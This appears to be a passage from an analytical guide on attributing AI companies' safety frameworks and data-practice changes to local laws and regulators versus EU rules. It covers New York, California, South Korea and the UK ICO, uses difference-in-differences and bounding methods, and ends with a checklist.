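New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must register with the state and publish a framework. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

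A company that published a framework in 2026 may therefore have been preparing for the New York law, whose penalties were not yet in force.

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53 and before the EU finished its code. But much of the New York law's present wording follows California's, so the dates alone don't show that New York acted independently. The original bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The amended law uses "more than fifty people", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and lists the same four crimes as California's.

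Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which begins to apply in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Because the laws resemble each other and regulate largely the same companies, they are not three independent tests of whether state laws work.

### Do other countries' laws come from the EU?

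Outside the United States, an analyst often has no binding local law to credit for a safeguard. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions they call AI middle powers, meaning economies with some influence over AI but no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes the EU and excludes the United States and China. For each jurisdiction, they recorded provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited practices and incident reporting as of 30 July 2026.

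Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required model developers by law to evaluate their models. Several of these jurisdictions have public bodies that test models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find.

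Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons before selling it in Canada, which has no frontier developer. On this evidence, a Canadian duty to evaluate models cannot explain the test. The explanation might instead be voluntary cooperation with a national testing body, EU or Californian law, or the company's own policy.

The mapping also helps avoid the opposite mistake of inferring copying from shared subject matter. Many governments cover the same four areas, which they could have taken from the Seoul commitments or the G7's principles for advanced AI as easily as from the AI Act. The term "general-purpose AI" is better evidence of EU origin, since Schwab and colleagues trace it as a legal concept to the Act. "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" point to California, since neither has a direct counterpart in EU law.

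In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anda Bologa argues that few governments have copied the AI Act. Peru has two laws that resemble it, and Norway is adopting the Act directly because of its close ties to the EU. Bologa found similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. The Canadian bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a version that industry pressure had already weakened. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland have preferred voluntary guidance or changes to existing law.

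Bologa gives three reasons. The Act is complicated, combining product safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. The EU also moved before international bodies had agreed on common principles. And the Act makes companies pay for documentation and assessments before they can sell their products, whereas Britain and Japan let them release products and watch for problems. Some governments may still copy the Act after a serious accident, because it would already be written. Since Bologa wrote, Vietnam has passed a law that also regulates AI as a product, so the number of similar laws has grown.

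### South Korea's partial resemblance

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's Act entered into force. Korea could therefore have copied from the EU, and its law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency. Bologa nevertheless treats it as a different kind of law. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, but they do not need an outside audit or a detailed technical file. The law has no equivalent of the EU's bans, and it comes with tax breaks and research funds for Korean companies.

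Whether South Korea counts as a case of EU influence thus depends on which part of its law an analyst examines. The EU may be partly responsible for a Korean transparency duty, even though South Korea rejected European-style checks before sale. An analyst who codes each provision separately, as with company policies, doesn't have to give a single yes-or-no answer for the whole law.

The size of the penalties also matters. The maximum Korean fine is ₩30 million, about €21,000, while the AI Act's largest fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover. If an American company labels its images in both places, Korean law may require the label in Korea, but any fear of a fine probably comes from the EU law. That would resemble the Canadian access requests, where companies seemed to honour a local right because of European penalties. However, a large company may also obey the Korean law to stay on good terms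 with the government, so the size of the fine alone does not establish why it complied.

### Copying the law without the protection

A country that copies the AI Act faithfully may still not protect what the EU wanted to protect. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, trace this problem to the Act's legal basis. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it relied on its power to harmonise rules for the single market. It then chose a product safety approach, so the Act treats an AI system much like a machine that must meet technical requirements before sale.

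Product safety law usually measures risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Almada and Radu argue that this works poorly for rights. Some harms to rights are hard to quantify, and others build up from many small harms. For example, a hiring tool might slightly reduce older applicants' chances at each of 500 employers. Together, the rejections could keep many people out of work, even though no single one would look severe.

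The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide much of what they mean in practice. A country that copies the text will depend on similar decisions, often made by the same bodies.

Almada and Radu still expected the Act to influence other countries, but they worried that spreading its form could weaken protection for rights, both in countries that copy it and in international treaties that the EU tries to model on it. They wrote before the Act was final and mainly about high-risk systems. The rules for those systems have been delayed, so nobody can yet check the prediction in practice.

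An analyst may record a copied law as a spillover of European protection when only the paperwork has spread. If the copy also replaced a stronger local proposal, the EU's effect on that country would be negative, and the earlier rule that a gap between places understates the true effect would no longer hold.

### Ten developers and the British regulator

British privacy law differs from these cases because it began as EU law. On 8 October 2026 the ICO named ten AI developers that had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

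The work behind the announcement began much earlier than the headlines suggested, with an ICO consultation on generative AI in January 2024. That December, Almond (2024), in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, reported a serious lack of transparency about training data and called on developers to explain how they used people's information. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise eleven developers. It chose them for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO paused its supervision of one of the eleven, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

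The commitments came from this programme, not from the ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which opened on the same day as the announcement. Dating the regulator's influence from October 2026 would miss nearly all of it.

The phrase "changed or promised to change" covers different things. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic had already updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data while developing a model. Apple had only said it would update its documents, including its legitimate interests assessment, to cover the purposes of training and its filters for excluding data. The ICO says it is checking whether the companies keep their promises.

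The legal duties were mostly not specific to Britain. Companies write a legitimate interests assessment to justify using data without consent, and the concept comes from the GDPR. According to Poireault, the ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for using the data, provide meaningful transparency, give people a way to exercise their rights, and adopt safeguards that reduce risk. EU law requires much the same.

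According to RPC's *Developing responsible GenAI*, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for guidance on the same subject while the ICO was consulting. A developer with users in London and Dublin therefore faced similar questions from British and EU regulators. An earlier British date would not prove that the ICO caused a change, because the developer could have been preparing for the EU guidance.

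The differences between the two regimes are more useful for tracing influence. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds that British and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail, required documents and the treatment of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Training on web text can collect such data, and no GDPR exception neatly covers this. The European board's draft guidelines would tolerate accidental collection case by case under four conditions. The ICO has acknowledged that current training practices make compliance with British law difficult and has raised the problem with the government. If Britain changes the law, the distinctly British rule could be a weaker protection.

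A useful test would be to compare dated copies of Anthropic's policy for British, EU and American readers. If only the British version changed, the ICO is the most likely cause. If all three changed on the same day, the company may have applied its response to the ICO everywhere, which would be a spillover from Britain to the EU. An analyst who used the EU as a comparison group would then find no effect from the ICO.

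DeepSeek is the most interesting company on the list because it does not seem to meet every European demand. The AI Act requires a training-data summary, but AI Accountability Lab found none from DeepSeek in August 2026. Its commitment to the ICO may therefore be partly due to direct contact with a regulator. But DeepSeek has also faced privacy regulators inside the EU, and making a commitment takes less effort than publishing a summary.

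Meta's arrangement for Muse is more clearly British in origin. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO says that it spoke to Meta before the November launch about how users understand and control the use of their data, and that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. Meta reports to the ICO under this scheme and agreed to it before Muse was available in the EU, so it was not extending an arrangement already running there. To find out whether the ICO also improved the product, an analyst would have to check whether British users already had the EU version's separate data controls in November.

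## Estimating what local actors added

Dates and matching wording can show that a local law or regulator probably influenced a company. To estimate the size of that influence, an analyst can sort firms by whether EU rules reach them, then compare the two groups both in a country that has the local law and in one that doesn't.

### Measuring EU exposure

A firm's location is a poor guide to its exposure. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, which covers banks, financial technology firms and other companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, distinguishes four forms of exposure. The examples here are invented.

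| Form of exposure | Example | Where an analyst can look |
|---|---|---|
| Direct legal duty | A Nairobi company sells credit scores to a bank in Milan | Terms of sale, customer lists, an appointed EU representative |
| Customer contracts | A data-labelling firm in Cairo agrees to let an EU client audit it | Supplier codes and tender documents; the contracts themselves are usually confidential |
| Market access | A Lagos software firm must show test results to keep its EU customers | Procurement questionnaires, share of revenue from the EU |
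| Supervisory or reputational pressure | Investors ask a Johannesburg bank about AI although the Act may not apply to it | Annual reports, group policies, regulators' letters |

The study assesses each AI system separately, because one firm can have several kinds of exposure. A Kenyan bank might produce credit scores that a European lender relies on, but use its fraud detector only in Kenya. The study suggests asking whether an EU customer receives the system, whether anyone in the EU can rely on its output, whether an EU company in the same group controls or uses it, and whether the firm has accepted AI duties in a contract. An analyst can treat a system as unexposed only if all four answers are no, and even then should look for reputational pressure.

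Researchers can therefore compare systems within a single firm. If the Kenyan bank adds human review to both systems after a Kenyan rule takes effect, EU customers are probably not the reason for the change to the fraud detector, unless the bank applies one policy to all its systems.

The analyst should record exposure before the EU rule. Otherwise, firms that leave the EU to avoid the rule will distort the comparison, as withdrawn products do. Contracts can create exposure before the law does. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, but a European bank may already be asking its suppliers to prepare.

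Public figures on exposure are coarse even for large companies. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese finance site's account of its stock-market filing, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That figure doesn't separate out the EU, and about 47% of sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, whose own customers could be anywhere.

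### Two countries and two groups of firms

Suppose country L passes a law requiring human review of AI decisions on request, and country M does not. An EU rule with the same requirement takes effect at about the same time. An analyst records how many firms offer this review before and after.

| | Adoption in L | Adoption in M | Rise in L | Rise in M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-exposed firms | 40% to 90% | 40% to 75% | 50 points | 35 points | 15 points |
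| Unexposed firms | 35% to 55% | 35% to 40% | 20 points | 5 points | 15 points |

The local law's estimated effect is 15 points in both groups. Unexposed firms in M face neither rule, so their 5-point rise is the common trend, the change that would have happened anyway. Exposed firms in M face only the EU rule, so their 35-point rise is the trend plus a 30-point EU effect. The 50-point rise among exposed firms in L therefore consists of 15 points from the local law, 30 from the EU rule and 5 from the trend.

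An analyst who didn't separate exposed firms from unexposed ones could mistake a difference in the mix of firms for an effect of the law. If 80% of firms in L were exposed and only 20% in M, average adoption would rise by 44 points in L and 11 in M. The difference of 33 points is more than twice the law's effect.

The estimate also needs a large sample. If the analyst surveyed 100 different firms in each group each time, the 15-point figure for exposed firms would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. With 400 firms in each group, the margin would be about 9 points. Surveying the same firms each time usually reduces the margin.

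### What happens when an assumption fails

The split assumes that effects add up, so that the local law adds 15 points with or without the EU rule. Suppose instead that the law leads a quarter of firms that would otherwise hold out to adopt. Among unexposed firms, 60% would be holding out, so the law still adds 15 points. Among exposed firms, the EU rule has left only 25% holding out, so the law adds about 6 points and adoption in L reaches 81% instead of 90%. Without the EU rule, 55% of exposed firms would have been holding out, and the law would have added about 14 points. When the estimates for the two groups differ this much, the two rules may be influencing the same firms.

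There must also be room for adoption to rise. If the EU rule had already brought exposed firms in M to 95% adoption, a law in L could add at most 5 points there, however strict it was. The estimate would correctly measure what the law added to the EU rule, but it would be a poor guide to what the law could do alone.

A further assumption is that EU influence does not spill over to unexposed firms. Suppose some of them copy exposed competitors, and this explains 3 of the 5 points in M and the same amount in L. The trend is then 2 points and the EU effect on exposed firms is 33, but the estimate for the local law stays at 15 because copying adds the same amount in both jurisdictions. If firms copy only in L, perhaps because they compete more directly there, the estimate wrongly attributes the effect of copying to the law. If that copying adds 10 points, the law's true effect on unexposed firms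 is 5 points instead of 15.

The local law can spill over too. Firms that operate in both countries may apply L's law in M. If this accounts for 5 of the 35 points there, the law's true effect is 20 points and the EU's is 25. The earlier spillover formula describes this error, with L in the EU's place.

A scandal in L could also raise adoption there by 10 points. If the law exempts small firms, the analyst can use them to measure the scandal's effect. Adoption among small firms would rise by 10 points more in L than in M, and subtracting those 10 points from the 15 among covered firms leaves 5 for the law. Statisticians call this a *triple difference*. It works only if the comparison of small firms has the same bias as the comparison of covered firms, as *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) explains. If customers blamed only large firms for the scandal,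 exempt firms would barely react, and the analyst would attribute the scandal's effect to the law.

Subtracting the unexposed firms' 15 points from the exposed firms' 15 points is also a triple difference. Because the law binds both groups, the result of zero shows only that it affected them equally, not that it had no effect. Even this estimate can be biased, because exposed firms tend to be larger. *Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (2025) shows that biases need not cancel when groups differ in such characteristics, so the analyst should compare firms of similar size before averaging. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) adds that simple subtraction can be severely biased when the analyst must adjust for such characteristics, and that it also misleads when laws start on different dates.

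### Why this does not work for frontier developers

The comparison suits banks, employers and software firms, which are numerous and vary in exposure, but there are few frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. Using Epoch AI's estimates of training computation from May 2026, CSIS identified only two, OpenAI and xAI, although Anthropic has also published a document to comply with the law. With eight companies, one company changing its decision would move the adoption rate by 12.5 percentage points.

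Nearly all these companies also sell in the EU, so the row for unexposed firms would be almost empty.

There is also no unaffected jurisdiction to compare against when estimating what local actors added. A developer tends to have one safety policy for the world, so a Californian law that changes the policy changes it in Texas, Japan and Germany as well. Comparing California with Texas would therefore show no effect, even if the law had one. The unit of analysis has to be the company, and the analyst has to estimate what each company would have done under EU rules alone.

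### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An analyst who can't observe that counterfactual can still calculate a range that must contain the answer. The economist Charles Manski developed the standard method, which *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies to a different problem. The analyst fills in every unknown outcome with its lowest possible value, then with its highest, and reports both results. These bounds stay valid even when some confounders are unmeasured, as *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) notes.

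Suppose nine of ten developers now publish their whole safety framework, under both a local law and EU rules. Each further assumption narrows the range of what the law can have added:

| What the analyst accepts | Adoption under EU rules alone | Added by the local law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | −10 to 90 points |
| The law led no company to publish less | 0% to 90% | 0 to 90 points |
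| Six of the nine would have published under EU rules alone | 60% to 90% | 0 to 30 points |

The figure in the top row is negative because the tenth company might have published if the law had not existed. This is conceivable, since a law that fines companies for breaking published commitments gives them a reason to publish fewer. The assumption in the bottom row needs evidence, for example that the six had published in full before anyone proposed the law and showed no sign of stopping.

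A range of 0 to 30 means that the evidence fits equally well with a law that achieved nothing and a law that changed what three companies did, so the range doesn't make 15 the best guess.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that the range can also hide useful information. Suppose the analyst drops the assumption that the law led no company to publish less, but finds proof that one of the three uncertain companies published because of it. The proven case adds 10 points, the two uncertain ones add 0 to 20, and the tenth company may subtract 10. The range is again 0 to 30 points, even though the law is now known to have worked in one case. An analyst should therefore publish the verdict on each company along with the bounds.

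These bounds measure what the local law added to EU rules. They don't measure what it would have added without EU rules, which can be larger. Suppose two of the six early publishers wrote their frameworks with EU rules in mind, so that only four companies would have published with neither rule in place. If eight would have published under the local law alone, the law would have added 40 points without EU rules, even though it added at most 30 with them.

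A donor who wants to know whether a campaign for the law made a difference needs the range of 0 to 30, while a legislator who wonders what would remain if the EU weakened its rules needs to know how strong the law is on its own. Researchers can study this while the EU's high-risk rules are postponed, because a local law on hiring software has no binding EU counterpart until December 2027, although some companies will already be preparing for one.

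### Wording that only one law contains

A phrase or definition that appears in only one law can show which law a company had in mind. For example, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, xAI stated that it was complying with California's law, quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk and discussed two main risks, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) did not name the Californian law. It used the term "systemic risk" throughout, cited the EU code in its footnotes and listed the code's four risks, including harmful manipulation.

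Californian law still applied to xAI at the end of those six months, and the EU duties had applied since August 2025, but the next deadline had changed. xAI issued the December version two days before SB 53 took effect and the June version about a month before the Commission could impose fines. An analyst who had read only one version would have credited the whole framework to one law. Neither law explains why xAI has a framework, since it had published a version in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53.

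The new wording is also weak evidence of new practice. In the June version, xAI describes specific measures for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no such section for manipulation. In December, it had required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test, before release. The June sections on risk use more of the EU's vocabulary, referring to acceptance criteria and safety margins, but they give no figures, which makes the document harder to check.

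Shared wording can't show which law influenced a company. CSIS argues that rules for frontier AI became similar because the same people and companies helped to shape them, and doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarity. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before chairing a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. Anthropic describes the frameworks that the code requires as building on Anthropic's own earlier policy. This overlap explains the similar texts better than it explains compliance, because a company may follow a rule mainly out of fear of EU fines, wherever the idea came from.

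Companies can also pick up EU wording from METR's template without any legal pressure.

### Measures the EU does not require

Better evidence comes from a measure that the local law requires and EU rules do not. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares California's law with the EU code. Unlike the code, California's law requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company began sending these summaries in 2026, EU rules would be very unlikely to be the reason. The summaries are the best marker of what the local law added, but they are confidential, so outsiders can seldom use them.

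Publication is easier to observe, since the EU code calls for publishing at most a summary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the frameworks companies publish under California's SB 53 must also cover internal use. Companies may redact these frameworks, which narrows the contrast with the EU.

The analyst also has to check that the measure is new. Californian legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many others already did. On this evidence, California had little effect on whether the leading companies had a framework, but it could still have added consistency, a legal duty and penalties.

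California certainly added a document, Anthropic's separate compliance framework. Anthropic's description of it lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. That matches California's list of risks better than the EU's.

Some local and EU duties overlap so closely that their effects can be told apart only in unusual cases. CSIS reports that the Illinois law requires third-party evaluation. The EU code also calls for outside evaluators, but excuses a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find qualified experts. An outside evaluation is therefore evidence of the Illinois law's effect only if the code would have excused the company from it.

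Employee notices are a similar case. California requires developers to tell certain staff about their whistleblower rights, and the EU code has signatories inform workers of their whistleblower policy once a year. An analyst would have to find a reference to Californian rights in a notice before attributing it to California's law.

### Firms without EU sales, and firms that refused the code

If a firm with no EU exposure adopts a safeguard after a local law takes effect, that is strong evidence that the law caused the change, particularly if similar firms elsewhere do not change. Many local banks and employers have no EU exposure, but almost all frontier developers have some.

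The nearest candidates may be outside the United States. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes safety frameworks from NAVER, a South Korean company, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates. An analyst would first have to establish what each sells in the EU. Both companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, so if their EU exposure proved to be low, their frameworks would mainly be evidence of what companies do without an EU or local duty. That would lower the estimates of what each kind of duty added.

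Refusing the EU code is weaker evidence, because the AI Act still applies. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which a company that refuses should explain how it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. Under these guidelines, the company may also receive more requests for information. Refusing can therefore make a company deal more closely with the code's requirements.

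Meta's case shows that refusing to sign the code can have little effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists a Meta framework dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the code. According to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta still maintained a framework in October 2026, by then renamed and at version 2.1. The AI Act, Californian law and Meta's promise in Seoul could each explain why it kept the document.

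An analyst can learn more from a company's refusal to sign when the company lacks something that signatories have. If signatories began hiring outside evaluators and Meta did not, the code would be a plausible reason, although companies that sign may have been more willing to hire them anyway.

The Future of Life Institute listed no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. This is a reason not to assume that EU rules alone would have led every developer to publish one, though the Commission could not yet enforce them in 2025.

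### How strong each test is

| Test | Strength | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording found in only one law | Moderate for a passage, weak for a practice | Templates, and documents written for the next deadline |
| A new measure that EU rules do not require | Strong for that measure | The company may have planned it already, or be following another law |
| Adoption by firms without EU exposure | Strong where there are many similar firms | Hidden contracts, and differences in size |
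| A safeguard at a firm that refused the code | Weak | The AI Act still applies |
| A safeguard missing only at such a firm | Weak to moderate | Firms chose whether to sign |

Suppose the three uncertain developers in the earlier example are called Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder had announced that it would publish only the summary called for in the EU code, then published everything two days before the local law took effect and cited that law. The analyst can credit Alder's full publication to the local law. Birch had committed itself to full publication before anyone proposed the law, so it would probably have published anyway. The analyst knows nothing about Cedar. Adoption under EU rules alone would then have been 70% to 80%, so the local law added 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with the earlier estimate of 0 to 30.

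If the outcome measured had been the broader one of having any framework, the law would have received no credit for Alder, because Alder would have had a framework under EU rules alone.

### A checklist

1. Define the safeguard narrowly, including whom it protects and what would count as having it.
2. Decide whether the claim concerns what the local actor added to EU rules or what it would have achieved without them.
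3. List every law, campaign and earlier promise that could explain the safeguard, with the date on which the company could first have read the requirement.
4. Record EU exposure for each system as it stood before the EU rule, checking all four forms.
5. Count independent decisions. A worldwide policy is one decision, however many countries it covers.
6. If there are many firms and some are unexposed, make the two-country comparison and report the two groups separately.
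7. If there are only a few companies, judge for each whether it would have had the safeguard under EU rules alone. Answer yes, no or unknown, and turn the answers into bounds.
8. Look first for new measures that the EU does not require, then for firms without EU exposure, and only then at wording and refusals.
9. Give the evidence to someone who doesn't know which actor is claiming credit, and see whether they reach the same verdicts.
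10. Publish the bounds, the verdict on each company and the assumptions that matter most.

### Common errors

- *Reading a lower bound of zero as proof that the local actor achieved nothing.* It means only that the evidence does not rule this out.
- *Treating every supplier outside the EU as unexposed.* If some suppliers have agreed to EU terms in confidential contracts, part of the EU's effect will look like a common trend.
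- *Crediting a local law with everything EU rules leave out.* The company may have adopted the measure years earlier, or another state may require it.
- *Adding up the credit claimed by different actors.* A campaign and the law it got passed can both truthfully claim the same rise.
- *Changing the outcome halfway through.* Evidence that a law made companies publish more does not show that it made them test more.
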